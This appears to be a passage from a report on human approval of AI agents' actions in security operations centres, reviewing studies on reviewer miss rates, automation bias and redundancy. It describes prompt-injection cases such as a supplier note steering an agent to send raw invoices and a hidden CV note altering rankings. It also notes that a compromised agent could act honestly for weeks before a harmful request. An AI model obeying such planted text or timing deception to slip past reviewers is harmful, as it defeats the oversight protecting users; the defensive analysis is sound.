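Irshad and colleagues' tests have a similar limit, because a program again took the user's place. They ran 24 browser scenarios with several models. Attacks succeeded 68 to 100% of the time without their approval screen, depending on the model, and never succeeded with it. The agents still completed 78% of the legitimate tasks. The screen therefore gave an attentive user enough information to refuse these attacks, but real users may be less attentive.

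### When permitted steps add up to a forbidden result

An accurate request can still hide harm that comes from earlier steps. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoices into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The request is harmful only because of what the file contains, since the user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name looks ordinary.

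The same thing could happen in a SOC. An agent might copy customers' personal data from a log into an incident report, and later ask to share the report with a supplier helping with the investigation. A reviewer who saw only the final request would have no reason to refuse.

Hossain and colleagues solve this by tracking where each file came from. A recorder that the agent cannot influence notes every operation. When the agent creates a file, the file inherits the history of everything the agent used to make it, even if the agent copied only part of the material. This may produce some unnecessary warnings, but sensitive data always keeps its history when it goes into a new file.

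Before a consequential action, the system compares that history with the user's original restriction and classifies the action as allowed, forbidden or unknown. It reports missing records as unknown instead of treating them as evidence of safety.

The reviewer sees the restriction in the user's own words, the exact action, and one statement of the combined effect. In the invoice example, the statement is that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would pass them to the auditor. The statement links to the recorded events so the reviewer can check it. The screen does not show whether the action breaks the restriction.

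To test this display, Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four displays. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, which gave 960 decisions. The most informative comparison is between the new display and the log in time order, because both contained exactly the same facts.

| Display | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension | Median decision time |
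|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Details, restriction and log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Adding the details, the restriction and the log reduced harmful approvals by 22.5 percentage points. Reorganising the same facts reduced them by another 8.3 points, or 10 fewer approvals out of 120.

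That second reduction might be due to chance. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate it at 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The estimated gain in comprehension, 5.1 points, is also uncertain, with an interval from −4.1 to 14.8. The evidence for faster decisions is a little stronger, with an interval of 0.1 to 11 seconds saved.

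The researchers acknowledge other limits. They did not register their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory. The volunteers were not professional reviewers, and real reviewers rarely face a queue in which half the requests are harmful. The new display also gave no benefit when the harm depended on a chain of several files. The volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests with either display.

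The study also assumed that every statement of consequences was correct. In a separate test, the tracking system identified 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and classified six as unknown. It identified 86% of the violations that depended on earlier steps when it had complete records of the agent's activity, but only 64% when the recorder captured part of that activity. A reviewer might trust a confident but incomplete statement more than a plain log, and Hossain and colleagues say the next study should test this by showing people wrong statements.

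A SOC can use the stronger part of the result without building a tracking system. For requests that share data or change a system, the gate can show the reviewer the restriction that applies and the records of how the agent prepared the action. Participants took about twice as long with either of the fuller displays as with the short description, so a SOC with many requests could not do this for all of them.

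### What no display can fix

If the evidence is false at its source, like the forged travel record described earlier, the gate will display it unchanged. Signing the request doesn't help, because the signature covers the false record too.

A reviewer may also lack the knowledge to interpret accurate evidence. Suppose the records show that an account copied an entire database at 2 a.m. This could be a theft or the nightly backup, and someone who doesn't know the company's backup schedule can't tell which. Banstola and colleagues found that analysts' decisions depended on this kind of knowledge about the organisation's systems, users and recurring alerts.

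The gate can help by showing who is responsible for the affected system and how to reach them. It should also let the reviewer answer "I can't tell", which should block the action and send the request to someone who knows the system. Otherwise, a reviewer who has a long queue and can only approve or reject may approve a request just because nothing in it looks wrong.

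## How often do reviewers catch a harmful request?

The earlier calculations assumed that an attacker who gets past the agent fools the reviewer 10% of the time (*h* = 0.1). Most experiments with people give higher rates, although none reproduces a SOC under attack. The results depend heavily on what the request looks like, how often harmful requests appear, and what the agent has already told the reviewer.

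### Seven actions nobody asked for

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested three ways of supervising an AI agent with 113 US adults who did not work in the software industry. Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day of emails, an airport trip and follow-up tasks. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 11 of which the day's tasks required. The other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

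Participants in one group approved or refused each of the 18 actions. In a second group, a language model had already allowed eight of the required actions, and participants decided the other ten, including all seven that went too far. Participants in the third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and opening private information. Software then applied the rules and sent the "ask" cases to the participant.

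| Group | People | Excess actions that ran | Approved by a person | Ran under an "allow" rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 34 | 96 of 238 (40.3%) | 96 | 0 |
| Model-assisted routing | 44 | 142 of 308 (46.1%) | 142 | 0 |
| User-written rules | 35 | 148 of 245 (60.4%) | 133 | 15 |

Participants explicitly approved 371 of the 386 excess actions that ran. Their rules did little to prevent this because they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and then approved two thirds of the excess actions they were asked about.

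After adjustment, the group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer excess actions than the group that approved everything (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1 points). The 14.5-point gap between the rules group and the model-assisted group was not statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Assignment was not fully random because later recruits all went into the rules group, but the result was similar among the 94 people who joined before that change. The experiment can't show why people with rules approved more.

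The model-assisted group is more informative about the two-approval rule. Its members handled ten requests instead of 18 and spent about 12 seconds on each instead of eight. Seven of the ten requests were for something nobody had asked for, and members still approved nearly half of those, so sending reviewers fewer requests is not enough to make them refuse the bad ones.

These actions were not attacks, and the screen described each of them truthfully. Some participants may have welcomed the extra help. In the group asked to approve every action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, a fairly harmless step. Excluding that action lowers the group's approval rate for excess actions from 40% to 32%. No real money or data was at stake. The 40% therefore measures how readily people let an agent exceed its task, which is related to *h* but not the same.

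### A game with 409,000 decisions

*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports results from a browser game on the Scale X website. The player supervises an AI coding agent and approves or denies its commands against the clock. Some commands are routine, and others would damage the computer or leak its secrets. Players made more than 409,000 decisions over more than 40,000 plays. Mean accuracy was 66.3%, which Wauters describes as missing one threat in three.

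| Type of threat | Missed |
|---|---|
| Obviously destructive commands, such as deleting everything on the disk | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes, such as planting a scheduled task | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running outside code | 33.4% |
| Reading files outside the task, such as stored credentials | 35.0% |

Players missed credential theft three times as often as obvious destruction. The command they missed most often, at 64.7%, ran a script with an ordinary name. The game's log, just above the approval prompt, showed that the script would send data to an outside address. Players missed the three commands of this type 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attacks that sent data out or ran outside code. A SOC's approval request should therefore state what a script does, because reviewers may not read a separate log.

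Players also varied widely around the average. In 7% of plays, the player approved every command. Players caught every threat in 35.2% of plays, but some did so by blocking almost everything. They caught every threat while blocking at most one in five safe commands in only 20.8% of plays.

The game is weak evidence of how often reviewers catch harmful requests at work. People chose to play it, could play more than once, and had nothing to lose by guessing. The clock probably increased mistakes. But players knew they were being tested, and about 34% of the commands they saw were threats, far more than a reviewer would see at work, which probably kept them alert. The differences between types of threat are more useful, because the same distortions applied to every type.

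### What practitioners say they do

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests."

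A third of the respondents said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher, because people were reporting on themselves.

Practitioners give some requests more attention than others. About 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% do so when a request is unexpected. When a request was for read-only access, 98.1% were more willing to grant it. This is sensible against an agent that makes honest mistakes, but an attacker can exploit it by choosing requests that get less scrutiny. For example, players of the Scale X game often approved reading a file of passwords, which changes nothing on the computer. Reviewers might check a request to close an alert just as lightly, since no system visibly changes.

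People may also be less strict in practice than they say. In the survey, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. Yan asked participants beforehand how the assistant should handle particular actions. In the group with rules, participants later approved 24 of the 56 requests for excess actions that they had said the assistant should never take. A SOC that asks its reviewers how careful they are will probably get an overestimate.

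### Noticing that an agent is misleading its user

A reviewer may also have to notice a problem without anyone pointing to a suspicious request. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 303 people recruited online, most of whom used AI tools frequently or every day. Each person completed three ordinary tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or answering emails, with help from an agent that the researchers had manipulated. In the hiring task, a hidden note in a CV changed the agent's ranking. The researchers later asked whether anything had seemed unusual, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

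Only 8.6% of people noticed anything when they saw a single warning at the start, compared with 20.0% when a small reminder accompanied every answer and 25.0% when an alert interrupted their work. Only 2.7% of those who saw the single warning could say what had happened, compared with 17.2% of those who saw the interrupting alert.

Interrupting alerts helped most when the agent's work was easy to check. When the task was writing a cover letter, they raised the share of participants who noticed the attack from 6.3% to 40%. When the task was comparing travel options, where participants would have had to check the prices themselves, the share rose only from 7.9% to 15%. Participants who missed the attack often trusted the agent more after seeing alerts, because they took the alerts as a sign of a careful system.

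None of these figures can be used as an estimate of *h*. The participants were working on a task and had not agreed to check the agent, so they were more like a manager reading an agent's reports than a reviewer deciding whether to approve a request. The interrupting alert appeared only when the agent's output was suspicious, and a real system would have to detect suspicious output before it could show the alert. The paper also gives two sets of group sizes, about 100 people per warning in one place and 183, 60 and 60 in another, which makes the comparison between warnings less reliable.

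Li and colleagues argue that expertise can make people more vulnerable, because experts concentrate on the quality of the work and trust the process behind it. Overall, 6.8% of domain professionals in their study noticed something after the single warning, compared with 9.6% of other users. A gap that small could easily be chance, but the figures give a SOC little reason to assume that technical staff will notice more than others.

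A harmful request may be especially hard to catch when it comes from an agent that is usually honest. In *Resistance Against Manipulative AI* (2024), people answered questions with hints from a language model, some of which were manipulative. They trusted 459 of the 1,373 manipulative hints, or 33%. Those who had seen more truthful hints were worse at recognising the manipulative ones. An attacker who controls an agent could therefore let it behave well for weeks before having it make a harmful request.

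### Why rare attacks are easier to miss

People miss rare things more often than common ones. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it mainly with visual searches. Wolfe and colleagues first examined it in 2005, using a simulated baggage-screening task. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* gives their main result, which was that people missed 7% of targets when 50% of trials contained one, but 30% when only 1% of trials did.

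One explanation, described in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, is that people who rarely find anything learn to give up sooner, and so never look where the target is. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* adds that people can also get into the habit of answering "absent" too quickly. Training doesn't remove the problem; according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, earlier studies found the effect in radiologists and US airport screeners.

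Sawyer and Hancock tested the same idea with email in 2018. They gave each participant 300 messages, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Accuracy fell roughly logarithmically, so each halving of the attack rate lowered it by about the same amount. Kaspersky, a security company, points out that the experiment had only 33 participants, all students, and a participant at the 1% rate would have seen just three attacks. Still, the results followed the same pattern as the image searches, and the task was much closer to a SOC's.

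As automation removes more attacks, people become more likely to miss those that remain, which Sawyer and Hancock called a "prevalence paradox". This applies to the two-approval rule because the agent decides which requests reach the reviewer. Suppose half of the requests reaching a reviewer are harmful, and the reviewer misses 7% of those. The agent then improves until only 1% are harmful. If the number of legitimate requests stays the same, the number of harmful ones falls by a factor of 99. But if the reviewer now misses 30% of them, the number that get past both checks falls only by a factor of 23. Improving the agent is still well worth it, but the reviewer contributes less.

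Most of the miss rates in this field are probably too low, because harmful requests are rarer in practice than in the studies. A SOC reviewer might go weeks without seeing one, but they made up 39% of the requests Yan's first group saw, 34% in the Scale X game, and half in Hossain and colleagues' study of approval displays.

The effect is hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts, which included forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. Only one helped: inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people got immediate feedback. It also produced more false alarms. A SOC could copy this with brief practice sessions full of harmful requests, but reviewers would then refuse more harmless requests afterwards. Since the evidence comes from searching images, the SOC should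 check that the sessions improve decisions about requests.

### False alarms and tired reviewers

A high volume of alerts causes a separate problem called alert fatigue, in which reviewers lose attention after handling too many alerts, most of them false alarms. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) cites earlier studies in which SOC tools produced many false alarms and analysts spent considerable effort checking them. It describes fatigue as a persistent problem that affects decision quality and workload management.

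Approval prompts can add to this load. Michael and Roesner (2026) note in *How Agents Ask for Permission* that people often grant too many permissions when prompts overwhelm them. Four of the five commercial agents they examined relied on frequent approval prompts at least some of the time.

The Scale X data hint at fatigue even within a short game. Players' miss rate fell over the first few commands, then rose again towards the end, however many commands they completed. Wauters acknowledges that players may also have been rushing as the clock ran down, and the game can't separate the two effects.

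Reviewers who try to be stricter will also refuse more legitimate requests. Players in the game blocked a harmless command to delete old build files 45% of the time, and one pointing the software at the company's own package server 59% of the time. In Yan's calmer setting, people who reviewed every action refused only about 6% of the required ones. If a SOC's reviewers refused legitimate requests as often as the game's players did, the extra protection would not last, because managers would soon want them to approve more.

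### Security analysts and a wrong verdict

The closest measurement of *h* for a SOC comes from Bono (2025), *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, which tested Microsoft's email-sorting agent with 167 professional security analysts from outside the company. Each analyst judged 25 real emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious, and earned more for being fast and accurate. One group of 52 worked without the agent. Another group of 56 saw the agent's verdict on each email and could read a short explanation. A third group received the emails in the order the agent would have chosen but didn't know an agent was involved.

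The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono created some. Each queue contained one malicious email, falsely labeled "not malicious" with a plausible explanation taken from a harmless message. If a SOC needs a reviewer's approval to close an alert, an attacker would want the reviewer to make the same mistake as an analyst who agreed with that label.

Analysts who saw the false verdict missed 46% of these emails, while those working without the agent missed 17%. Each analyst saw only one such email, so the 46% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. Automation bias probably accounts for much of the difference. The 46% matters most for estimating *h* because it measures how reviewers perform when the agent has already failed.

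Errors in the other direction were also common. When the agent wrongly called a harmless email malicious, 54% of the analysts agreed with it. But 48% of the analysts working without the agent made the same mistake, and the difference could be due to chance. If a "malicious" verdict led to blocking the sender, an attacker who got the agent to accuse an innocent company would also get the reviewer's approval about half the time.

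Bono concludes that organisations should let the agent close the emails it judges harmless and show analysts only the rest. Analysts mostly agree with its harmless verdicts, and they found malicious emails up to 6.5 times as fast under this arrangement. The time saved is a good argument for it when the agent's errors are accidental, but a weaker one when an attacker is trying to cause them. Analysts still caught 54% of the malicious emails wrongly labelled harmless, so removing their review would roughly double the success rate of attacks that fool the agent.

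A real attacker might do better than 46%. The emails in the trial were genuine phishing, but nobody had written them to fool both this agent and its reviewers, and the false explanations were generic. One email in five was malicious, compared with about one in eight in the original sample. The analysts also knew that when the agent called an email harmless, it was right only about 95% of the time. Reviewers might be more trusting in an organisation whose agent had never visibly failed.

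Analysts can do considerably better on ordinary alerts. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that investigate incidents, reports that experienced human analysts under time pressure typically detect 85 to 90% of real attacks and miss 10 to 15%. Its only source for these figures is "SOC operational data", so it's hard to know how reliable they are. The miss rate is fairly close to the 17% for the analysts who worked without an agent.

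### What to assume for *h*

A defender should assume an *h* of about 0.5 when the reviewer sees the agent's verdict before deciding. This is slightly worse than the 46% in Bono's trial, to allow for rarer attacks and better explanations. About 0.2 is reasonable if reviewers judge the original evidence without seeing the verdict. The 0.1 used in the earlier calculations is a good target, but a SOC should not rely on it without testing.

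The difference is large. The table assumes, as before, that the agent is fooled 30% of the time and that each try costs 10 against the agent and 100 against the reviewer. The fourth column assumes that half of the reviewer's refusals lead to a report that ends the attack. The last column shows how often a compromised agent would get at least one harmful request approved if it could make only two.

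| *h* | Chance per try | Expected cost per success | Eventual success with reports | Success within two requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3% | 1,333 | 18% | 19% |
| 0.17 | 5% | 784 | 29% | 31% |
| 0.46 | 14% | 290 | 63% | 71% |

Even if the reviewer misses 46% of harmful requests, adding the reviewer raises the attacker's expected cost from 33 to 290. Most of that increase comes from the assumed cost of 100 for each attempt to deceive the reviewer. If the false explanation that convinces the agent also goes to the reviewer at no extra cost, the expected cost is only 72. A small approval budget also gives much less protection at this miss rate than when the reviewer misses one request in ten.

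A single value of *h* is a simplification. The Scale X results ranged from 11.7% for obvious destruction to 64.7% for one disguised script, and an attacker would choose something like the script. A SOC should therefore estimate *h* separately for each kind of request and use the worst figure when deciding how far to rely on the reviewer.

None of these studies combined professional analysts, rare harmful requests and an attacker who changes approach after each refusal. Studies of analysts tend to be small. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) had 12 analysts and 12 students judge 16 simulated alerts each. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* describes a planned 40-participant study but postpones it because of limited resources and the need for ethical approval.

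Measuring how often reviewers miss harmful requests takes a much larger study when those requests are rare. Estimating the miss rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 harmful requests, so if 1% of requests are harmful, reviewers would have to make about 10,000 decisions. An adaptive attacker makes the miss rate harder to estimate, because it then depends on how good the attacker is and how much the attacker learns from each refusal.

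A SOC can collect this evidence more easily than a university because its reviewers already make these decisions. Planting two harmful requests a week would give about 100 a year without making such requests common. The planted requests should use attacks that have already fooled the agent, and the testers should revise them after each refusal, as a real attacker would. The gate must recognise the planted requests and discard any that a reviewer approves.

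## Does a second checker make the first less careful?

A person who knows that another check exists may look less closely. If so, adding a human reviewer could lead an organisation to neglect its AI security agent, and the agent could make the reviewer less careful.

One possible cause is automation bias. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on a series of experiments, describes two errors that this bias can produce. People make a commission error when they follow a machine's wrong advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it. They make an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine didn't point it out. In a SOC, an analyst who approves the agent's mistaken request to disable an account makes a commission error, and one who overlooks an intrusion because the agent didn't mention it makes an omission error.

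The other cause is diffusion of responsibility, in which people feel less responsible for a task because others share it. Skitka cites a 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people watched a screen for brief flashes. Groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone.

The people who run the agent might become less careful in this way, though the software itself doesn't. Engineers who expect the reviewer to catch mistakes may put off testing the agent against new kinds of planted text, or set it to approve doubtful cases.

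### When lost care cancels the gain

Suppose 10% of attacks fool an agent working alone. The organisation adds a reviewer and then neglects the agent, so 30% of attacks now fool it. If the reviewer misses a third of those, the attacker's chance of getting both approvals is 0.3 × 1/3, or 10%, the same as before the reviewer was added.

In general, if the agent's failure rate rises from *a* to *a′*, a reviewer with miss rate *h* reduces the attacker's chance only if

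*h* < *a*/*a′*

The table shows the attacker's chance of success per try for several reviewers. The 17% is the miss rate of Bono's security analysts without the agent's verdict, and the 46% is their miss rate when given a false verdict.

| Reviewer misses | Agent still fooled by 10% | Agent now fooled by 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 3% |
| 17% | 1.7% | 5.1% |
| 33% | 3.3% | 10% |
| 46% | 4.6% | 13.8% |

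In the bottom right cell, the organisation would have been safer with a well-maintained agent and no reviewer.

A second checker may still raise the attacker's costs when it doesn't lower their chance of success. At the earlier costs of 10 per attempt on the agent and 100 per attempt on the reviewer, each success against the well-maintained agent alone costs the attacker 100. Each success against the neglected agent and the reviewer who misses a third costs 400. That advantage disappears if the story that fools the agent also reaches the reviewer at no extra cost.

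The agent can also make the reviewer miss more attacks. An attacker facing only Bono's analysts would succeed 17% of the time. With the agent added and its verdict visible, the attacker has to fool the agent first, but the analysts then miss 46% of the attacks that do. The pair does better than the analysts alone only if fewer than 37% of attacks fool the agent (0.17/0.46). If 30% do, as in earlier examples, the attacker's chance of success falls only from 17% to 14%. Hiding the verdict would lower it to about 5%, provided that the attacks that fool the agent are no harder than average for the reviewer to catch.

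### Two people and one unreliable aid

Skitka first measured how much an automated aid reduces a person's vigilance. Eighty students flew a simple simulated aircraft, keeping it on course while watching four gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced when they needed to respond. It stayed silent at six of the 100 events and gave wrong advice on six other occasions. Skitka warned these students that the aid could fail and told them the gauges and map were always right.

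Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18. They also followed its wrong advice an average of 3.92 times out of six, even though they underestimated it, guessing on average that it caught 81% of events when it caught 94%. Overall, they did better than the students without it, responding correctly to about 89 events instead of 84. An aid can therefore improve average performance while making people much worse at the cases it gets wrong, and an attacker would aim for those cases.

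A second experiment tested whether another person would help. Skitka recruited 144 students, who worked as 48 pairs and 48 individuals. Both members of a pair had to watch for events. Only the pilot steered and pressed the buttons, and the co-pilot also did multiplication problems. Across all conditions, participants made an average of 1.85 omission errors out of six when the aid was silent, and 3.25 commission errors when it gave wrong advice. Pairs did no better than individuals on either type of error. The journal version by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reports the same result.

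If each person had independently missed 31% of the unannounced events (1.85 out of six), both members of a pair would have missed only about 10%. The pairs missed far more. However, the experiment can't show that people relaxed because they had a partner, since the co-pilots may have been busy with their sums, or noticed a problem and not spoken up. A SOC reviewer who handles approvals between other tasks is in a similar position to the co-pilot.

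In Skitka's study, students taught about automation bias made 2.59 commission errors, compared with 3.84 for students given ordinary training. Telling students that they must verify the aid's advice made no reliable difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to every message. None of these measures reduced omission errors. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports a similar pattern in image searches. A strong warning about the computer's errors reduced over-reliance, but a milder one had no effect.

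This is another reason to require both approvals to close an alert. A reviewer who wrongly agrees to close one makes a commission error, which training is more likely to prevent than an omission error.

### Mammograms with missing prompts

Breast screening offers evidence from professionals. Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, and a trained reader decides whether to recall the patient for more tests. The software may leave a cancer unmarked, much as a manipulated agent may label an intrusion benign.

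Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, chose 60 mammogram cases, half of them cancers. The detection software had failed to mark 20 of the 30 cancers correctly. Twenty readers saw the cases with the software's prompts, and 19 others saw them without. The table gives the share of cancers that each group recalled for further tests.

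| What the software had done | Readers with prompts | Readers without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only the wrong places | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing | 21% | 46% |

Overall, readers recalled 52% of the cancers with prompts and 68% without. The gap was widest where the software had marked nothing. Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the films, but even after these were removed, readers recalled 33% of unmarked cancers with prompts and 54% without.

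Readers without prompts also did better on the cancers that the software had marked correctly. That difference could be chance, but the two groups may have differed from the start. Alberdi and colleagues ran the second study only after seeing the surprising results of the first, so they couldn't assign readers at random. The readers without prompts also recalled slightly more healthy patients, so they may have been more cautious. Some of the 25-point gap for unmarked cancers could therefore come from differences between the readers rather than from the software.

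The readers with prompts had used the software in an earlier trial, where it missed about 30% of cancers. Nobody told them that it would now miss two thirds. Of the ten who answered a questionnaire afterwards, four thought it had missed the same proportion as before, and five found its prompts more useful than before. A human reviewer may be equally slow to notice that an attacker has found a way to fool the agent.

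Alberdi and colleagues suggest two explanations. Readers may have stopped searching early when they saw no prompts, or they may have noticed something suspicious and taken the lack of a prompt as a sign that it was harmless. Showing a reviewer more evidence would help only with the first problem, because in the second the reviewer has already seen the evidence and dismissed it.

The earlier trial allows a fairer comparison, because each of its 50 readers judged all 180 cases both with and without prompts. On average, the prompts made no significant difference. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed the data and found two opposite effects within that average. With prompts, the 44 weaker readers caught 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, while the six best readers caught 14.5 points fewer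 of the 15 hardest (95% interval 3.4 to 25.7 points).

The researchers chose these groups after examining the data and call the analysis exploratory, and six readers are very few. Still, a SOC shouldn't assume that its best analysts are immune, especially when it relies on them for the hardest cases. Newer software can cause the same problem. Inside Precision Medicine describes a later study in which German and Dutch researchers found that suggestions from an AI system could bias radiologists and make their readings less accurate.

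### Double-checks in hospitals

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a high-risk drug before giving it to a patient. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the right drug and dose without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for example by saying, "This is five milligrams, isn't it?"

Westbrook and colleagues' *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) shows that nurses rarely made independent checks. Observers in a children's hospital watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses, of which hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563. The nurses made an independent check for 36 of these (1.0%) and a primed check for 3,296 (92.5%). For the other 231, they made an incomplete check or none.

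Where the policy required a double-check, the odds of an error were 11% lower with one, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher, so a useful benefit is still possible. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether independence helps. Double-checks took an average of 6.4 minutes each.

Where double-checking was optional, nurses did it for 26.3% of doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. Nurses may check more carefully when they have a reason to. The researchers didn't assign the checks, so it's also possible that more careful nurses ask for more of them.

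The wider evidence is mixed. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2019) reviewed 13 studies and judged three to be of good quality. One of these linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no significant link, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the policy. Only three of the 13 studies reported whether and how they separated independent checks from primed ones. The review concluded that there was too little evidence to say that double-checking reduces errors.

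The good-quality study without a significant result still gives some reason for optimism. In 2018, Douglass and colleagues randomly assigned 43 pairs of nurses to give a simulated patient either a drug that needed two checks or one that needed a single check, and planted errors in both. A third of the nurses in the double-check group caught a wrong dose, compared with 9% in the single-check group. All of the nurses in the double-check group caught a wrong drug, compared with 54% in the single-check group. The sample was small, and the two groups handled different drugs, so the nurses may have been more careful with one drug for reasons other than the number of checks.

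The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, which works to prevent medication errors, agreed that good studies were scarce, but its *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* argues that hospitals should keep using independent checks selectively. This seems reasonable, because most of the evidence that double-checking does little comes from checks that were not independent. However, that evidence doesn't show that independent checks work.

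A second check can fail even when both people discuss the step that contains the error. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that nurses could still have caught at the double-check, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses had discussed the incorrect step without recognising the error.

A reviewer who opens a request and first reads "Recommend closing, matches approved travel" is making a primed check. The gate's log would record two approvals even if the reviewer looked at nothing else. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a later review, similarly notes that hospital records can show that a double-check took place but not that it was independent.

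### Sagan's argument about nuclear guards

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many American experts wanted more guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could make the sites less secure. In *How a System Backfires* (2008), Ghaffarzadegan describes and simulates the three mechanisms Sagan gave for this effect.

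The first is common-mode error, in which one faulty part brings down the whole system. A second engine helps an aircraft if the first stops, but it could also catch fire and destroy the plane. Similarly, each extra guard is another person who might help the attackers. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, cites a database in which guards were responsible for 41% of insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry.

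This mechanism is weaker under the two-approval rule because a corrupt reviewer can't approve anything without the agent, while a corrupt guard may be able to open a door alone. The danger returns if reviewers also get access to the agent's settings or the log store.

Sagan's second mechanism is social shirking, a diffusion of responsibility in which each guard does less because others are on duty. The reviewer and the engineers who maintain the agent could both behave this way.

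The third mechanism is overcompensation, in which people who feel safer take more risks. In a SOC, managers might let the agent control more important systems because a human has to approve its actions. A harmful action could then do more damage, even if the two checks made it less likely.

Bunn (2004) replied to Sagan in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*. He accepted that guards affect one another's performance but argued that Sagan had not shown that extra guards do more harm than good. To illustrate shirking, Sagan had assumed that a single guard is 75% effective and that each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so that with six guards nobody does anything. Bunn pointed out that no public data supported these numbers. If each extra guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, the force as a whole becomes much more effective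 than in Sagan's model and never collapses.

Even under Sagan's assumptions, a second guard improves security. Two guards would each be 60% effective, so both would fail 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), compared with 25% for one guard alone. Without shirking, both would fail only about 6% of the time, so shirking removes roughly half the second guard's benefit. A third guard would make security slightly worse, so an organisation needs better evidence to add a third approver than to add a second.

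Bunn also argued that extra guards can make each guard more effective. Some guards at American nuclear plants had told interviewers that they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned. A larger force might stay and fight, and would have enough people to put two on critical tasks. But managers may enlarge a force by making the same guards work longer hours, which leaves them tired. A SOC that adds approvals without adding staff would have the same problem.

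Ghaffarzadegan summarises three other replies. Yellman thought Sagan overemphasised the dangers of redundancy. Apostolakis doubted that an extra guard counts as redundancy, since one guard can't necessarily do the whole job alone. Carroll thought the most important effect of redundancy was that it makes people feel safe, which is close to Sagan's point about overcompensation.

In Ghaffarzadegan's simulation, insiders could make the system backfire when the number of guards grew faster than the organisation's ability to supervise them. Shirking wasted effort and made the insider problem worse. Overcompensation didn't cause a failure by itself but left the system more vulnerable to insiders. These results follow from the equations he chose, so they show that Sagan's argument is coherent, but not that it is true of real sites. Sagan said at a Stanford event that his exchange with Bunn had made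 them both realise how little good empirical work existed on insider threats (CISAC transcript, 2017).

### Judging before seeing the agent's verdict

The most direct remedy for automation bias is for the reviewer to record a judgement before seeing the agent's. The gate shows the reviewer the evidence, and reveals the agent's explanation only after the reviewer has answered and given a short reason. If the reviewer then wants to change a refusal to an approval, the gate should send the case to a second person, because a persuasive false explanation could have changed the reviewer's mind.

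Experiments on searching mammograms give this some support. People missed fewer cancers when they searched each image before seeing the computer's marks than when the marks were there from the start, without raising more false alarms.

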